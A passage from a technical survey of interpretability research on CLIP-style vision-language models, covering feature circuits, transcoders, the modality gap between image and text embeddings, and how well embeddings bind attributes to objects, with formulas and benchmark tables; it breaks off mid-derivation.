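In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the circuit for a photograph of a tennis ball runs as follows (counting layers from zero):

1. In layers 0 and 1, features respond to the background around the ball.
2. In layers 2 and 3, features respond to its texture.
3. In layer 4, one feature detects the edges on both sides of the ball and another the lower edge.
4. In layer 5, these edges lead to a feature for round objects, followed by one for several round objects in layer 6.
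5. In layers 7 and 8, the features respond to balls.
6. In layer 9, a feature responds to the curved stripes of a tennis ball, and the model predicts "tennis ball".

People wrote the labels after looking at the images and patches that activated each feature most. The gradients show that the features are connected, but not that the layer 5 feature detects roundness rather than, say, a yellow-green disc.

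The study tests its circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness here is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit's features keep their values:

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

The causality measure is how far the activations of the circuit's later features fall when a layer's selected features are removed. Both results summarise performance over circuits ranging in size from no features to all of them.

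| Circuit in CLIP | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 27.0% | 31.1% |
| Features, simple gradients | 52.2% | 43.0% |
| Features, corrected gradients | 82.3% | 53.8% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 32.4% | – |

Selected features do far better than random ones or neurons, and much of this advantage depends on a correction for the noisy gradients of vision transformers. The causality result is more modest. CLIP's circuits are also less faithful than an ordinary image classifier's circuits, which reached 94.1%. The readable diagrams contain only a few features per layer, but the percentages also cover much larger circuits. The 82.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the tennis-ball diagram accounts for the prediction.

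A practical test on the ordinary classifier supports the connections more directly. The circuit for "freight car" included a feature for graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet. Using only one photograph per class, the researchers found this feature and a similar one for each of six other classes, then removed them. The model became better at telling images of the real object from images showing only the misleading cue, and the area under the curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

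Averaging over tokens keeps the circuits small but removes the layout of the image. A circuit with "left edge" and "right edge" features can't show whether both edges belong to the same ball. Because the method compares the residual stream before and after a layer, it doesn't reveal whether attention or the MLP made the connection.

### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

Transcoders make the MLP's part explicit. An SAE reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts the output, again through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such transcoders on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16:

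$$z_i = \phi(x_i E_i), \qquad \hat{y}_j = \sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W^{i\to j}$$

The vector $x_i$ is the input to the MLP in layer $i$, $E_i$ is the layer's encoder, and $\phi$ keeps only some activations (128 per token in the TopK version). The matrix $W^{i\to j}$ maps the features of layer $i$ to a contribution to $\hat{y}_j$, the predicted MLP output in layer $j$. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{y}_j$ and the real output over all layers.

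The transcoders explained about 85–95% of the variance, depending on the model, the dataset and the version of $\phi$, with the largest errors in the middle layers. To test whether this was good enough, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs' outputs with the transcoders' predictions while the model was running, so that errors in one layer affected the next. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for ViT-B/32. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

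| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Class token only, all 12 layers | 61.7% | 43.4% | 80.9% |
| All tokens, last 5 layers | 62.1% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| All tokens, last 9 layers | 54.8% | 41.3% | 75.4% |
| All tokens, all 12 layers | 51.1% | 39.1% | 68.9% |

The class token is a weaker test of the transcoders than the patch tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues found that mean-ablating the direct effects of all MLPs reduced accuracy only slightly, so the MLPs may contribute little here that a transcoder could get wrong. The patch tokens are a harder test because the late attention heads copy their content into the embedding. The errors there add up and lower ImageNet-100 accuracy by more than 11 points. Ordinary transcoders, which predict only the MLP output of their own layer, did slightly better in this test, with 70.1%.

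The advantage of the cross-layer version is that it divides each MLP output into shares by source layer. The share of layer $i$ in the output of layer $j$ is

$$\frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot\hat{y}_j}{\lVert\hat{y}_j\rVert^2}, \qquad c_{i\to j} = z_i W^{i\to j}$$

If two layers contribute (2, 0) and (1, 1), the sum is (3, 1), and the shares are 6/10 and 4/10. A negative share means that a layer's contribution partly cancels the others. For patch tokens, most of each output came from features in the same layer, while features from many earlier layers contributed to the class token's output.

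Chatzoudis and colleagues checked these shares by removing contributions to the last MLP output. On ImageNet-100, removing the source layer with the largest share lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four largest left it at 80.6%. The other datasets don't show the same contrast. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.7% without the largest source and to 60.0% with only the top four, and on COCO neither change lowered the score by more than 0.3 points. Removing a contribution also deletes its constant part, which mean-ablation would have kept, so some of the drop on ImageNet-100 may not reflect lost information about the image.

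The transcoders leave the attention layers unchanged, and attention layers are the only ones that move information between patches. A feature graph built from transcoders can therefore show how an MLP turns edges into a curve on one token, but not how the model combines curves from different patches into a ball.

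## Why image and text embeddings occupy separate regions

Naming an image feature after the closest word would be simple if pictures and words lay in the same part of the shared embedding space. In practice, image embeddings form one cluster and text embeddings another, even in models trained to match them. The usual measure of this modality gap is the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

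$$\text{gap} = \lVert \mu_{\mathrm{img}} - \mu_{\mathrm{txt}} \rVert$$

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between image and text embeddings in six models. On LAION, a collection of web images with captions, the gap was between 0.51 and 0.72 for the CLIP and OpenCLIP models, 0.97 for SigLIP and 1.08 for SigLIP 2. For comparison, two unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. The gap also depends on the data. For OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, it was 0.51 on LAION and 0.77 on ImageNet.

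### A small example

Suppose every image embedding has the form $0.6g + 0.8s$ and every caption embedding has the form $-0.6g + 0.8s'$, where $g$, $s$ and $s'$ have length 1. The direction $g$ separates images from captions, while $s$ and $s'$ represent content and are orthogonal to $g$. If $s$ and $s'$ each average to zero, the gap between the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding is 1.2.

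| Pair | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| An image and its own caption ($s = s'$) | −0.36 + 0.64 | 0.28 |
| An image and an unrelated caption ($s$ orthogonal to $s'$) | −0.36 + 0 | −0.36 |
| Two unrelated images | 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |

The image is closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption. But the gap adds the same −0.36 to every caption's score, so the right caption still ranks first among captions. Zero-shot classification and ordinary image-text retrieval would not reveal this gap, because they rank candidates that are either all captions or all images.

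### What the distance between the means leaves out

Subtracting each group's mean from its embeddings reduces the gap to zero by definition. After Dhimoïla and colleagues did this with CLIP embeddings, a linear classifier could no longer tell images from captions. However, a threshold on each embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image embedding still separated captions from images with 99% accuracy. The two groups therefore still occupied different places around their shared centre.

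Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found such leftover differences in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that the direction in which the pooled image and text embeddings vary most is almost the same as the direction between the means, and accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared gap. The difference between two means is always a single vector, so the informative results are that this vector nearly matches the direction of greatest variation and that it hardly changes from one half of the data to the other.

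A gap can also be small because all distances are small. Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the gap by the typical distance of embeddings from their own mean in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*. They added small trainable layers to FLAVA, an image-text model, and compared ordinary outputs with outputs that are non-negative and sum to 1. On COCO, one layer with ordinary outputs had a gap of 0.411, and another with constrained outputs had a gap of 0.021. After the division, the values were 0.438 and 0.475, so the constrained layer did slightly worse on this measure.

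### Proposed causes

Liang and colleagues described the gap between image and text embeddings in 2022 and traced it to the state of the networks before training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights have different cones, so images and captions start out apart. Training does not bring them together. In the researchers' simulation, moving the two groups towards each other raised the loss only when the temperature was low and the data contained mismatched pairs.

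Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, show that a gap can form without separate cones. They trained two small vision transformers on handwritten digits, giving each its own randomly altered copy of the same picture. Both encoders started with identical weights, so their embeddings overlapped at first. CLIP reaches OpenAI's cap of $t = 100$ in training, which corresponds to a temperature $\tau = 1/t$ of 0.01. At that temperature, the two encoders' embeddings separated immediately and ended 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always identify which encoder an embedding came from. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the gap was about 0.07 and the classifier was little better than chance. Separate cones may still contribute to the gap in CLIP.

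Yaras and colleagues attribute the gap to optimisation dynamics and propose fixing the temperature instead of learning it. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues tested this in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026). Fixing the temperature reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.12 on COCO and from 0.86 to 0.14 on CIFAR-10. On AV-MNIST, which combines pictures, recordings and names of digits, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.24. The learned temperature evidently affects the gap, but fixing it does not reliably reduce the gap.

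Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an imbalance of information between images and captions. A caption such as "a dog on the beach" leaves out the breed, the weather and the framing, so the text encoder cannot reproduce everything that the image encoder represents. This imbalance is not necessary for a gap either, because one appeared in the digit experiment, where both encoders received equally informative pictures. The imbalance could still make the gap in CLIP larger by making some matching errors unavoidable, and such errors are central to Mager and colleagues' explanation.

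At a low temperature, the loss for an image whose right caption does not score highest is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{\text{best wrong score} - \text{right score}}{\tau}$$

Suppose an image has two candidate captions, and the right one scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.35. With a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, the loss is about 5. If training moves both scores halfway towards their mean, the ranking is still wrong but the loss falls to about 2.6. For an image where the right caption scores 0.35 and the wrong one 0.30, the same change raises the loss only from 0.007 to 0.08. In this example, shrinking the differences lowers the total loss if the model misranks more than about 3% of the images.

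If all captions have nearly the same score with an image, they are at nearly the same angle from it, as they would be in a tight cluster at some distance from the images. The last step of the argument is informal, since it shows that a gap can lower the loss but not that training must produce one.

This argument leads to a remedy that Mager and colleagues call xNCE. In standard training, the wrong answers for an image are all captions, but xNCE includes other images among them. With a gap as large as in the example above, an unrelated image would score 0.36, higher than the right caption's 0.28, so the loss now penalises the gap. The table shows their results from fine-tuning OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO. The retrieval column gives the share of images for which the right caption ranked first.

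| Training | Gap | Retrieval | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| xNCE, 1% mixed | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% mixed | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Mixing 1% of the embeddings removed most of the gap without hurting retrieval, which supports the explanation. xNCE's gain on ImageNet only offsets part of the drop caused by fine-tuning on COCO, since Morelli and colleagues report 68.3% for the same model without fine-tuning.

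These analyses all concern the softmax loss, but the two SigLIP models, which use a sigmoid loss, have the largest gaps of the six models that Dhimoïla and colleagues measured. A gap can therefore form without the softmax loss's comparison between captions in a batch, and the 2026 derivations do not explain why it forms under the sigmoid loss.

### Shared and single-modality features

A sparse autoencoder trained on both kinds of embeddings can show which features images and captions have in common. In 2025, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features were active only on images or only on text. Taken at face value, this would mean that CLIP has one "dog" feature for images and another for text, which is odd for a model trained to match the two.

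Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the split can come from the SAE. Many different dictionaries reconstruct the same embeddings equally well. For example, an SAE can represent a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" with one shared dog feature plus an offset for each modality, or with two unrelated features that already include the offsets. To choose between such solutions, the researchers assume that a truly shared feature has equal energy in both modalities, where energy is the average squared activation. For feature $k$ with activation $z_k$,

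$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{images}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{captions}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

The assumption is hard to satisfy. For example, many photographs show sky that their captions do not mention, so a sky feature that works for both modalities would still have more energy on images.

In training, the researchers do not enforce equal energy directly. They add a penalty that is lowest when a matching image and caption activate the same features:

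$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_i^{\mathrm{img}},\, z_i^{\mathrm{txt}}\big)$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $z_i$ lists all feature activations for one member of pair $i$, and the weight $\lambda$ is about 0.0001. The penalty is stricter than the assumption behind it. Identical activations imply equal energy, but a feature could have equal energy on images and captions without ever being active on both members of a pair.

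Dhimoïla and colleagues checked the method on artificial embeddings generated from features they had chosen. The shared features had the same direction in both modalities in one dataset, as the assumption requires, and different directions in the other. The distance column shows how far the learned feature directions are from the true ones, so lower is better. Matching accuracy is the average cosine similarity between the activations of each true feature and those of its learned counterpart, so 1 would be perfect.

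| Artificial data | SAE | Distance | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | Standard | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Assumption holds | With penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Assumption violated | Standard | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Assumption violated | With penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |

The penalty helped in the cases it was meant for and did little harm in the others. All four SAEs explained at least 99% of the variance, so reconstruction quality would not have shown that the standard SAE had found the wrong features. Even with the penalty, the SAE recovered the activations only partly, with a matching accuracy of 0.52.

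### Results on six models

The researchers then trained SAEs on a million LAION pairs for each of the six models, with 20 active features per embedding. They counted a feature as shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy came from images. This definition is generous because it includes features with up to 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other. However, most features had energy that was either clearly concentrated in one modality or split about evenly between the two.

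The alignment ratio in the table compares the part of matching pairs' similarity that involves a shared feature with the part that comes from single-modality features alone. The last two columns show how often the right partner ranked first among 256 candidates, before and after the researchers removed all single-modality features from the reconstructions.

| Model | Ratio, standard SAE | Ratio, with penalty | LAION retrieval | COCO retrieval |
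|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 88.2% → 76.0% | 53.4% → 43.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 90.9% → 89.1% | 56.6% → 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.1 | 16.0 | 95.2% → 93.3% | 61.7% → 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.7 | 16.6 | 96.4% → 96.4% | 67.8% → 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 1.4 | 2.2 | 90.7% → 90.1% | 63.6% → 58.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 30.7% → 31.3% | 63.6% → 60.0% |

The results support a weaker claim than Dhimoïla and colleagues' conclusion that shared features account for all of the alignment between images and text. Retrieval on LAION hardly changed in five of the six models, but CLIP's ViT-B/32 lost 12 points, and on COCO every model lost 3 to 10 points. SigLIP 2's ratio of 1.5 also means that shared features are involved in only about 60% of its alignment.

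The comparison also starts from a low accuracy because it uses SAE reconstructions. CLIP's ViT-B/32 classified 60% of ImageNet images correctly with its original embeddings, 35.0% with reconstructed embeddings and 34.0% with shared features alone. Reconstruction caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and the experiment cannot show what the 25 points lost at that step depended on.

The features also clarify the gap. A few single-modality features have very high energy. Those for text point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and nearly every caption activates exactly one of them. In effect, they are one constant offset, much like $g$ in the example, that the SAE has split into variants. The other single-modality features are weaker and more specific. Some respond to badly cropped pictures or logos, others to news text or lists of names.

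Removing all the single-modality features reduced the distance between the image and text means on LAION to 0.03–0.07, but the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distributions, fell by only 25–48%. In the nearest-neighbour test on CLIP, accuracy at telling captions from images dropped to 63%, compared with 99% after centring and 50% for guessing. Single-modality features therefore explain much more of the gap than the difference in means does, though probably not all of it.

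### How much the penalty shapes the answer

The penalty favors using the same features for matching pairs, so a higher alignment ratio is partly a direct result of the training objective. The useful range of $\lambda$ is also narrow. In CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect when $\lambda$ was below 0.0001. Above 0.001, it produced features that were active on every input, which satisfy the penalty without representing anything. The researchers chose the largest value that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05.

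Retrieval after removing single-modality features is a better test, since the penalty does not target it directly. The type of SAE mattered as much as the penalty. The researchers used a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time, much as TextSpan picks texts. On CLIP's ViT-B/32, removing this SAE's single-modality features lowered retrieval by 22 points without the penalty and 12 with it. With a plain TopK SAE that had the same number of active features and no penalty, retrieval fell by only 5 points.

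This comparison makes it less likely that the penalty created the shared features, and it weakens the claim that ordinary SAEs miss them. The number of features that appear to belong to one modality depends on the SAE, so the split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found is not by itself evidence that the model represents visual and verbal concepts separately.

### When closing the gap helps

The example at the start gave every caption the same coordinate along $g$. In real models the coordinate varies. Sharma and Saxena write $\beta_x$ and $\beta_t$ for the coordinates of an image $x$ and a caption $t$ along the gap direction, and $x_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ for the rest of the two vectors:

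$$x\cdot t = x_\perp\cdot t_\perp + \beta_x\beta_t$$

For an image with $\beta_x = 0.6$, a caption at −0.55 scores 0.03 higher than one at −0.60, other things being equal. This is the same as the difference between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example of zero-shot classification. The gap direction therefore gives some class names an advantage unrelated to the rest of the content. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image coordinate from the images, 27% of the predictions changed. Of all images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so the advantage had helped slightly more often than it had hurt.

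They compared four operations that other papers often group together as removing the gap. Mixed search looks for the matching item in a pool of both images and captions. Its score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top.

| Operation | Zero-shot accuracy | Image-text retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average coordinate along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.132 |
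| Remove the coordinate entirely | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.135 |
| Remove the coordinate and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full mean of each modality | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.169 |

Mixed search improved every time. In a larger set of tests, the original embeddings scored 0.0002 because unrelated items of the same kind ranked ahead of the right answer. Removing the gap direction raised the score to 0.216, while removing the next-largest direction of variation raised it only to 0.0013.

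Rescaling hurts retrieval most because it divides each caption's embedding by its remaining length. A caption at −0.6 has a remaining length of 0.8 and one at −0.5 has 0.87, so the first is scaled up more, regardless of what it describes. Correcting for these lengths raised retrieval from 70.7% to 84.4%, close to the original 85.1%.

Closing the gap also helps group images and captions by topic. In the example, a matching image and caption are each 0.6 away from their midpoint, purely because of $g$. Grassucci and colleagues shifted the embeddings of a video-text model until the gap was zero, and a measure of clustering quality rose by 17.5 points while retrieval hardly changed. When they also trained models with a loss that pulls matching pairs together, the clustering score on COCO rose from 13.0 to 23.6, but retrieval fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. Training with a fixed temperature had already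 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.12 without improving that score, so the new loss must have changed more than the distance between the means.

### Comparing an image direction with a word

CLIP scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so a good label for an image feature has to score higher with that feature than other words do. It should also score higher with that feature than with other features, because some words score higher with every image direction due to their coordinate along $g$. Subtracting each modality's mean before scoring removes the average offset but leaves the variation between words.

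TextSpan already avoids part of the problem by subtracting a head's average output. The split of the cat and dog scores also avoids part of it, because it uses the difference between two captions.

No correction helps if a feature has no counterpart in language, which may be true of the feature that responds to badly cropped pictures. Running captions through the same SAE can flag such features, because one that is never active on text is a poor candidate for a one-word label.

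The same caution applies to adding text directions to images, such as adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to that of a photograph of a red shoe to search for a blue version. The sum also contains the text offset, so it resembles neither image nor caption embeddings. Using FashionIQ, a dataset of clothes with descriptions of how two items differ, Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the shared features of the description. For SigLIP 2, this reduced the accuracy of distinguishing the resulting vectors from real image embeddings from 99% to 61%. Retrieval improved only from 78.7% to 79.8%, because the ordinary sum already usually ranked the right garment well.

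## What the embeddings keep of word order and of which attribute belongs to which object

Comparing a vector with the caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" is informative only if the caption's embedding records which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this binding. Suppose that the text encoder simply added up one vector per word and ignored the small words:

$$g(T) = v_{\mathrm{red}} + v_{\mathrm{cube}} + v_{\mathrm{blue}} + v_{\mathrm{sphere}}$$

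If a text encoder only added up word embeddings, "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" would have the same embedding. An image encoder that added up the colours and shapes it detects would have the same problem. A model that treats its input as an unordered collection of concepts behaves like a bag of words. CLIP's architecture doesn't force this, because the text encoder receives the position of every word, and attention can combine a colour with a shape in either encoder. Experiments are needed to determine whether CLIP behaves like a bag of words in practice.

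### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang et al., 2022) has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words. In one example, one caption describes three people and two windows, and the other describes two people and three windows. An example counts toward the text score if the model picks the right caption for both images, toward the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and toward the group score if it does both.

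| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

A pure bag-of-words model would embed both captions identically, so the same image would score higher with both and the image score would be zero. CLIP's image score is well below chance, which suggests that its embeddings of the two captions are usually so similar that one image scores higher with both.

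Winoground also tests other abilities. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. CLIP's text score was 81% on a group of 26 examples that includes "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the words change meaning as well as position.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a larger and more targeted test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with over 50,000 cases. In the attribution and relation tasks, the model sees an image and chooses between a correct caption and a swapped one, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so chance is 50%. CLIP scored 62% on attribution and averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verb relations.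 In the order tasks, the model chooses between the original caption and four shuffled versions, so chance is 20%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer an explanation in the same study. They shuffled the words of all captions in two retrieval datasets, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them, and most models still matched images and captions almost as well as before. Contrastive training rewards this kind of matching, so a model can do well in training without learning which word belongs with which.

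### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP's RN50x4 model choose the colour of one of them. It chose between five colours in captions of the form "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple". The model was right 92.9% of the time when the picture showed a single object, but 1.1% of the time when it showed two. In 93.2% of the two-object cases, it chose the colour of the other object.

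A model that picked one of the two colours at random would be right about half the time, so something must favour the wrong colour. Yamada and colleagues suggest that "purple lemon" covers more of the image than "yellow lemon", because "lemon" already accounts for the yellow, while "purple" accounts for part of the aubergine beside it, which the caption doesn't mention. When they repeated the test with unnaturally coloured objects, CLIP chose the right colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%, which is close to what a bag-of-words model would do.

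Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, object to tests whose captions describe only one of several objects. CLIP learned to find the caption that best fits the whole image, and by that standard "purple lemon" is a reasonable answer. The 1.1% figure therefore exaggerates the binding failure. A fairer test uses captions that name both objects, with the colours swapped in the incorrect caption.

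### Tests that a model can pass without the image

Swapping words in a caption often produces nonsense, which a model can reject without looking at the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving the captions of ARO and two similar benchmarks to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks, these models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models. Winoground's text score avoids this problem because a text-only model gives the same caption the higher score for both images, and each caption is right for only one of them.

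SugarCrepe replaces the nonsensical captions with wrong captions that ChatGPT was instructed to make fluent and plausible. People removed captions that were accidentally true. The researchers then selected examples so that neither of two text-only models favoured the correct captions overall. The benchmark has 7,512 examples, and chance accuracy is 50%. Some wrong captions replace or add a word, and others swap two words in the original.

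A bag of words changes when a word is replaced but not when words are swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 80% on replaced words and 62% on swapped ones.

CLIP's poor results on ARO still count against it despite Hsieh and colleagues' objection, since clues in the text should make the test easier. The objection mainly undermines claims of improvement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with shuffled captions as extra wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised the score on ARO's COCO order task from 48% to 86%, but on SugarCrepe's swaps only from 62% to 75%.

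Contrastive models tested in 2026 still had trouble with binding. *Auto-Comp* (2026), which generates its tests automatically, found that they recognised single objects well but that their performance collapsed on complex binding. Training on swapped captions helped on its Swap test but barely on its Confusion test, where attributes repeat within a scene, so models trained this way may learn to detect swaps without learning to bind in general. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that C²LIP, a contrastive model trained without swapped captions or other deliberately difficult wrong captions, improved on all the composition tests, most of all on binding attributes to objects. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes attribute binding as a persistent bottleneck, harder than relations because colour and material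 are so closely tied to the objects that have them.

### Binding inside each encoder

All these tests compare an image with a text, so they can't show whether the failure lies in the image embedding, the text embedding or the comparison. Koishigarina and colleagues separated these possibilities using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and two sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each: CLEVR, with cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and PUG:SPARE, with 12 kinds of animal in eight colours.

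For each object, the researchers trained one linear probe on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. The cube probes, for example, predicted the cube's colour. The test scenes contained combinations of two coloured objects that were absent from training. Keeping both encoders fixed, the researchers also trained a matrix $A$ that transforms the text embeddings before the comparison, which makes the score $\mathbf{x}\cdot A\mathbf{y}$.

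| Test | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP picks the right caption over the swapped one | 58% | 50% |
| Probe on image embeddings names the object's colour | 96% | 95% |
| Probe on text embeddings names the object's colour | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP with matrix $A$ picks the right caption | 95% | 94% |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%. That baseline is too low, because even a bag-of-words representation would contain the two colours in the scene. In CLEVR, the two objects have the same colour in one of eight combinations, so guessing between the known colours would be right 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56% of the time.

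For their own, more demanding control, the researchers trained new encoders only to list the colours in a scene. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so learning to list colours evidently does not erase all information about which object has which colour, especially in text. CLIP's image embeddings still beat the control by 30 points, which is strong evidence that they contain this binding information.

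Image embeddings retain less information about which attribute belongs to which object as scenes become more crowded. As the number of objects rose from two to ten, probe accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for text. In another test, a classifier had to detect a red sphere among red cubes and green spheres, where neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification stayed at chance. Counts of red objects and of spheres would also reveal the red sphere, but only if they were accurate to a single object.

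### How two bound embeddings can fail to match

As with any probe, these results don't prove that the model uses the information, in this case for the similarity score. Both embeddings can contain binding while their comparison ignores it. For example, let $s$, $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal vectors of length 1, with $s$ representing everything that the original and swapped scenes have in common. The image encoder outputs $s + 0.1u$ for one arrangement and $s - 0.1u$ for the other, and the text encoder does the same with $v$ in place of $u$.

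Suppose an image has the embedding $c + 0.1u$ and its caption has $c + 0.1v$, where $c$, $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The signs of $u$ and $v$ encode which attribute belongs to which object, so swapping the attributes in the caption changes its embedding to $c - 0.1v$. A probe could read the arrangement from either the image or the caption embedding, but the image's cosine with both captions is 1/1.01 = 0.99. If a matrix maps $v$ to $u$ and leaves $c$ unchanged, the correct caption scores 1 and the swapped one 0.98.

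Koishigarina and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The weights of the image and text probes had a cosine similarity of 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE, so the two encoders represent binding in largely different directions. Applying the matrix raised the similarities to 0.75 and 0.65.

The researchers also trained the matrix on real photographs and captions from COCO, using ViT-B/32. The last column shows the results of training without the shuffled captions.

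| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP | CLIP with matrix | Matrix, no shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attribution | 50% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 64% |
| ARO relation | 50% | 63% | 81% | 82% | 59% |
| ARO order (COCO) | 20% | 48% | 86% | 81% | 32% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 50% | 62% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.1% | 56% | 53% | 46% | – |

The matrix has 262,000 numbers and performs almost as well as NegCLIP, which changed all 151 million parameters. This supports the view that much of the information was already in the embeddings. However, the gains on ARO nearly disappear when the matrix is trained without shuffled captions, and ARO's wrong captions are made by similar shuffling. SugarCrepe's swapped-word captions are better evidence, because the matrix helped there with or without shuffled captions in training. The matrix also lowered the ImageNet score by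 10 points.

The 95% result on CLEVR comes from a test in which every pair of a colour and a shape had appeared in training, though in other combinations. The dataset has only 24 such pairs. On a version that kept whole pairs, such as "brown cube", out of training, the matrix reached 1.29% and fully fine-tuned CLIP reached 0.25%. The matrix therefore seems to align the pairs it has seen without learning a general rule for matching colours to objects.

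### When a sum of vectors can represent binding

Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that CLIP's embeddings of composite phrases are approximately sums with one vector per component:

$$g(\text{red cube}) \approx u_0 + u_{\mathrm{red}} + u_{\mathrm{cube}}$$

Here $u_0$ is the average embedding of all the colour-shape phrases, and $u_{\mathrm{red}}$ is the average embedding of the red phrases minus $u_0$. These vectors come from whole phrases, so they can differ from the embeddings of the individual words.

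An additive structure like this does not have to be a bag of words. With two objects, the components could be "the cube's colour" and "the sphere's colour", each with its own vector for red. The sum for a red cube and a blue sphere is then

$$u_0 + u_{\mathrm{cube:red}} + u_{\mathrm{sphere:blue}}$$

and swapping the colours changes it, unless going from red to blue shifts the embedding by the same vector for cubes as for spheres. Koishigarina and colleagues' results suggest that the shifts are similar but not identical.

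Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is unavoidable for any model that scores pairs by a single cosine. They start from two requirements: an image of two objects should be close to both of them and far from all others, and changing an object's colour should move its embedding less than changing the object. They then look for the best position for an image of objects $x$ and $y$. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best position is the normalised sum of the embeddings of $x$ and $y$. They model a coloured object as the object's embedding plus a multiple of the embedding $t$ of the colour word. With colours $a$ and $b$, this gives

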